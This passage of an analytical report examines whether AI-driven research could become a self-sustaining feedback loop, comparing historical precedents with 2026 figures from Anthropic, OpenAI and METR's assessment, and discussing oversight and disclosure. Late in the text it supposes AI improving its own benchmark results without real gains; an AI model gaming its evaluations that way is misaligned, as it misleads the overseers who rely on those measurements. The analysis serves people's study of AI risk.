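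Salvaggio's point about signals also applies to the older machines, since Maudslay did not know his screws still had faults until Troughton examined them. Salvaggio adds that AI agents are usually many copies of the same trained system, so without varied input their choices may converge, much as a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker settles into a howl.

The three-plate method shows that a closed loop can still improve if its test is good enough. An AI system can measure whether a new program runs faster than the old one without outside information. But it needs information from people to determine whether the program does what they want, as Whitworth needed a copy of the inch.

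### Shorter cycles and cheaper copies

A company can almost immediately start using an improved AI system to help develop the next one. Hardware takes much longer, and even Jalapeño took just under 20 months.

But AI also has slow steps. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation needed a new run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year, however good the AI researchers became. A company might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but nobody knows how far that can go. AI's cycle length differs from that of earlier technologies in degree, and compilers show that a short cycle is not enough to keep a loop going.

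Copying is a bigger change. Toolmakers such as Warner & Swasey had to train every new worker, but once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate how many that might be. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. In one test of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. The computers could therefore do the work of

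10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. But even the low estimate is 2 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. For comparison, research effort on chips took more than forty years to grow 18-fold.

Engineers have copied drawings for centuries, and they could also copy SPICE, Berkeley's program for simulating circuits, but the person using the copy still had to learn the trade. AI is the first production technology that makes it possible to copy the trained worker as well, in the form of a trained model.

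However, extra copies may duplicate one another's work. If *λ* in Jones's equation is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues also suggest that an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. In that case, the quality of the copies would matter more than their number.

### Generality and physical goods

A better lathe did little to help a steelworks discover high-speed steel, but AI systems can write code, design circuits and plan experiments. A system that exposes a new bottleneck might therefore also help remove it. This is the best reply to Vinding, though it holds only if AI is good at the work needed to remove the bottleneck. An AI agent can quickly test a change to a program, but Chan and colleagues expect that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments.

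Tools have become more general over a long period. Wilkinson's mill bored cylinders, Brown's universal milling machine made drills, gears and cutters, and a computer can run any program. AI continues that trend, so its generality differs from that of earlier tools only in degree. The difference is potentially large, because Rosenberg's toolmakers had to wait for an industry with a suitable problem, while a general AI system could search for suitable problems itself.

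Hanson doubted that even a general machine mind would improve in one leap, and compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but no one expects a planner to discover a theory of cities and suddenly build a vastly better one. Cities work well because people got many details right, and Hanson expected minds to improve gradually, in the same way. The Jalapeño results suggest something similar for chips, since AI's gains shrank as the parts got larger.

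Most earlier loops also depended heavily on physical goods. More engines required more iron, and better chips required new factory equipment. Chan and colleagues focus on software because better programs can make AI more capable on the chips a company already has. Compilers and automatic differentiation did this on a small scale. If software improvements were enough, AI research could accelerate for a while without new mines, factories or power stations. Steam engines and machine tools could not have done this, so the difference is one of kind.

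A software feedback loop may not last long, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that show which ideas work. If small experiments predict what will happen in large systems, a fixed stock of chips could support a great deal of progress. If they don't, the hardware shortage that Vinding expects would come early. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Even if the loop succeeded, the rest of the economy would still face ordinary physical limits, including the years it takes to build a chip factory.

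### Can precedent settle the question?

There are few cases to reason from. Suppose someone lists eight earlier feedback loops: lead screws, surface plates, machine tools, steam engines, chips, compilers, EURISKO and Engelbart's tools. None of them ran away. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a few trials, says that after *n* trials without a runaway, the chance of one in the next trial is

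1 / (*n* + 2).

With eight cases, the rule gives 10 per cent. But chips went through about 25 doublings between 1971 and 2022, and counting each doubling as a trial gives 3 per cent. Counting only machines that invented their own new methods might leave just EURISKO, which gives 33 per cent. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but several are not, since Maudslay trained or employed many of the people who came after him.

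People usually choose their cases after learning how they turned out. Maudslay's lathe is famous, while few people have heard of the master-screw lathes that came before it. Studying only famous technologies therefore makes feedback loops look more powerful than they usually are. A sceptic can make them look weaker by choosing compilers. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which cases to use. Hanson compared the arrival of machine intelligence with earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard, and said that only the origin of life was a comparably large event. Nothing in the billions of years before the first self-copying molecule would have suggested what was coming.

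Hanson replied that people can compare very different things if they choose features that suit the purpose. A hammer's length and the weight of its head help predict how hard it hits, but someone deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm needs to know that it conducts electricity. He trusted concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases, while Yudkowsky had mostly worked out his own concepts. Yudkowsky answered that choosing the relevant features already takes some understanding of causes. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because one knows what it does to nerves and muscles, and the second method can work even if nobody has taken the poison before.

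He applied the same reasoning to trends. Moore's law depended partly on how fast human engineers think, so he would not extend it to engineers who think a million times as fast. He acknowledged that such arguments support only loose conclusions, such as that progress ought to speed up. They can't provide a doubling time, so they were not enough to support his forecast of weeks or hours. Hanson put the chance that his own pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

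The fact that no earlier loop ran away is weaker evidence than it seems. Let *H* be the claim that AI research will keep accelerating for a long time once machines do all of it. History counts against *H* to the extent that this ratio is greater than one:

P(no runaway so far, if *H* is false) / P(no runaway so far, if *H* is true).

No earlier machine did all the research behind its successor, so we would expect to have seen no runaway improvement whether or not *H* is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the historical record should hardly change anyone's opinion of *H*. The record does refute the claim that every feedback loop runs away, but so does the ordinary practice of using a compiler to compile its own next version.

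The cases are more useful as evidence about the parts of the loop. Yudkowsky often compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron causes *k* more. If *k* is below one, a single neutron leads to a total of

1 / (1 − *k*)

neutrons, counting itself. That makes 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Above one, the number keeps growing until something stops it. A person who had seen only small piles of uranium could truthfully say that none had ever run away. But by measuring how the reaction grew as they added uranium, physicists could estimate when *k* would reach one.

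Chips give an estimate of the return to research, machine tools show how weak links slow progress, and wartime factories show how quickly an industry can expand. These estimates are useful even though none of these feedback loops led to runaway growth, but they might change when machines replace people. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested growth models mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

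It is also too easy to dismiss every precedent by saying a key condition is new this time. In 1962 an admirer of Engelbart could have said that no earlier tool had helped people handle ideas, so no earlier case applied. The premise would have been largely true, but Engelbart's team still did not achieve runaway self-improvement. Anyone who claims that AI is different should say what we would expect to see before the new condition is fully met.

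If Chan and colleagues are right that the share of research AI does is what matters, progress should speed up as that share grows, well before it reaches 100 per cent. If AI did most of the work and the pace hardly changed, that would suggest that the remaining human tasks or a shortage of computing power were limiting progress. A faster pace would be evidence for their view, but it would not show that the acceleration could sustain itself, because AI companies have also been buying far more computing power.

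## How strong is AI's own feedback loop in 2026?

AI companies have begun to publish how much of their research AI does and how fast their models improve. One can use these figures to estimate the strength of AI's feedback loop in much the same way as for chips. Most estimates suggest that in 2026 the loop was already speeding up progress but was too weak to sustain the acceleration without more people and computers.

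### How much of the research does AI do?

Using figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. This is weak evidence about research as a whole, because people still decide what the code should do.

Across research and development more broadly, Anthropic reports that the share of work AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Yet Naam reads an Anthropic graph as showing that AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks and completed none autonomously. The two accounts probably use "autonomously" differently. If so, AI helped with almost everything, did about a quarter of the work under high-level supervision, and did nothing entirely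 by itself, which is still weak recursion in Ball's terms.

If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them.

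Naam stresses a less impressive result from OpenAI's earlier data: in the first seven months of the year, the company's models could reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, while a Claude model managed three hours on a coding benchmark. Naam infers that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. The 15-minute figure is consistent with the 46 per cent figure, because tasks that an agent completes four times in five are much shorter than those it completes about half the time.

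OpenAI's models succeeded on 86 per cent of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. If a three-hour task were simply twelve such tasks in a row, and every one had to succeed, the success rate would be

0.86¹² ≈ 16 per cent.

The measured rates are higher, so agents may be correcting some of their own mistakes. Alternatively, agents may fail at some tasks, even short ones.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but far smaller than some AI researchers report when asked directly.

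### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

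METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

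The result depends partly on which models one counts. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which did not include the newest unreleased models, was 1.7 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

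Anthropic has been using more and more computing power, but steady growth in compute would not explain the change of pace in October 2025. The index rises by about the same amount each time training compute triples, so if compute tripled every year both before and after that date, the index would rise steadily. Compute could explain the change only if it had started growing faster, and METR is confident that this was not the cause.

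METR's finding concerns the compute used for training, but running AI agents also takes compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic did something similar, the speed-up that METR attributes to AI came partly from running more AI, not just better AI.

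METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but that METR did not think these factors could explain why it lasted.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

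Even so, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. If compute and better methods each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra compute for experiments, tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because ideas are getting harder to find, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

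This is close to the 12 in the polls but far from the 1.7 implied by OpenAI's headcount question. Anthropic's researchers may get more from their models, but the gap also suggests that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The index result comes with a published range, but readers have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust.

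Anthropic has promised extra precautions once AI doubles its rate of progress. In its August risk report, the company said it had not reached that point. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's July models had already doubled its rate of progress, and Cotra thinks the company had reached that point by October. But AI could double a company's rate of progress without creating a feedback loop that keeps accelerating.

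### What does a doubling imply?

A loop that is too weak to sustain its own acceleration can still double the rate of progress. Let *S* be the strength of the whole loop, so that progress becomes self-sustaining when *S* is above 1. Suppose that outside inputs, such as people and chips, keep growing as before and would produce a pace of 1 by themselves. Each round of improvement then adds to the next, as neutrons do in a chain reaction, and if *S* is below 1, the pace eventually settles at

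1 / (1 − *S*).

A strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67, all below the threshold. The pace takes time to settle, so a doubling within about a year could mean the loop is somewhat stronger than 0.5.

However, the pace of progress would also double if *S* were above 1, and would then keep rising instead of leveling off. One year of faster progress is too short a record to tell the two cases apart. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year is an extrapolation that assumes the acceleration compounds.

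### Three estimates of the loop

Researchers have also tried to estimate the loop's strength from its parts. The table puts their results on the same scale as METR's doubling.

| Source | What it describes | Strength (threshold = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | AI in 2026 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI from early 2025 to mid-2026 | about 0.6 |
| METR's doubling, by the formula above | Anthropic, year to October 2026 | about 0.5 |
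| Ho and Whitfill | AI research after full automation | 1.2–1.9 |

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year while research effort tripled, which puts the return to research, *r*, at about 1. They also estimated that gaining one point on the Epoch index requires methods about 15 per cent more efficient. With *r* at 1, that takes about 15 per cent more research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore add about 15 per cent to research effort to produce the next one-point gain.

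To see how much models really added, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers little help at the start. Later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent a point, against the 15 per cent needed.

The fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers' work is only one part of research effort. If it accounts for half, the gain falls to 4.4 per cent a point and the loop's strength to 0.28. If researchers also became only twice as productive, the strength falls to 0.14, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's estimate is 5 to 10 times, so Cunningham and colleagues' method can produce his answer with more cautious inputs.

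Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that methods as a whole become ten times as efficient each year, which would raise *r* to ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent a point. A gain of 9 per cent would then be enough. Another estimate they list, 2.5 times a year for the largest models, would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. The data available in 2026 therefore can't rule out that the loop had already passed the threshold, although the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated, which makes this less likely.

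The link from better models to more research also seems to be getting stronger. The staff who reported being 12 times as productive had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, this doubling would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model were less than 4.5 points better. But some of the increase may have come from running more agents, and the polls are weak evidence.

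Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated that *r* ranges from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite these estimates to show what might happen once AI does all the research. Today, a better model helps with some research tasks, and people do the rest. After full automation, methods that make AI twice as efficient would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research capacity would then grow in proportion to AI efficiency, so whether progress accelerates would depend only on *r*. These estimates are consistent with the result from Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper Whitfill co-wrote, because the two describe different stages of automation.

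Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If *λ* in Jones's equation is 1, methods would have to double in efficiency about seven times to reach that speed when *r* is 1.9, but about 20 times when it is 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about nine and a half doublings in efficiency. On that record, seven more doublings seem possible, but 20 would require a million-fold improvement.

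Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously one day, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he thinks returns would keep diminishing. His main disagreement with Chan and colleagues is therefore about *r* after full automation, which nobody can yet measure directly.

### Computing power, data and training time

Even an *r* above 1 would not be enough if AI researchers ran short of something else, such as computing power. Experiments already use most of the computing power they have. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

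The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on whether larger models need larger experiments. Suppose a company can test a new method reliably only with an experiment at least a hundredth the size of its biggest training run. If that run grows tenfold while the company's supply of chips stays the same, the company can do only a tenth as many tests. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible if experiments have to grow in this way, but they don't know whether experiments do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. This suggests that small experiments miss some of the gains, although researchers may get better at using them to predict results at larger scales.

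Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Training on answers that a computer can check avoids this shortage in coding, mathematics and parts of AI research. For work that is harder to check, Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI could improve its own benchmark results faster and faster without getting much better at most of the work people value.

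Training runs of three months or more slow the loop, but new models can appear more often than that. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Their training may have overlapped, in which case each model could have helped with only part of the work on the next.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

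### What would companies have to publish?

The most useful missing figure is how companies divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI. Economists need it to measure research effort, and so to estimate *r*. Suppose that running AI took 10 per cent of a company's research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, while everything else tripled. Weighting each input's growth by its share of spending, total effort grew by a factor of

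3^0.9 × 100^0.1 ≈ 4.3.

If methods became three times as efficient in a typical year with this much growth in effort, *r* would be about 0.76 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 15 to 20 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research.

They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast methods are improving, and for the share of technical advances that AI produced. An experiment could give some research teams a better model than others and compare their progress. It would be easier to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone made little difference but doubling both helped a lot, a shortage of compute would soon limit the benefit of adding AI researchers.

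Tests of the models alone can't replace these figures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, wants more data from inside companies and says Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI.

OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to report such indicators publicly. Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals applies to some of these indicators, since a record of which methods worked best would be valuable to a competitor. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors, who could check the figures without publishing the methods.
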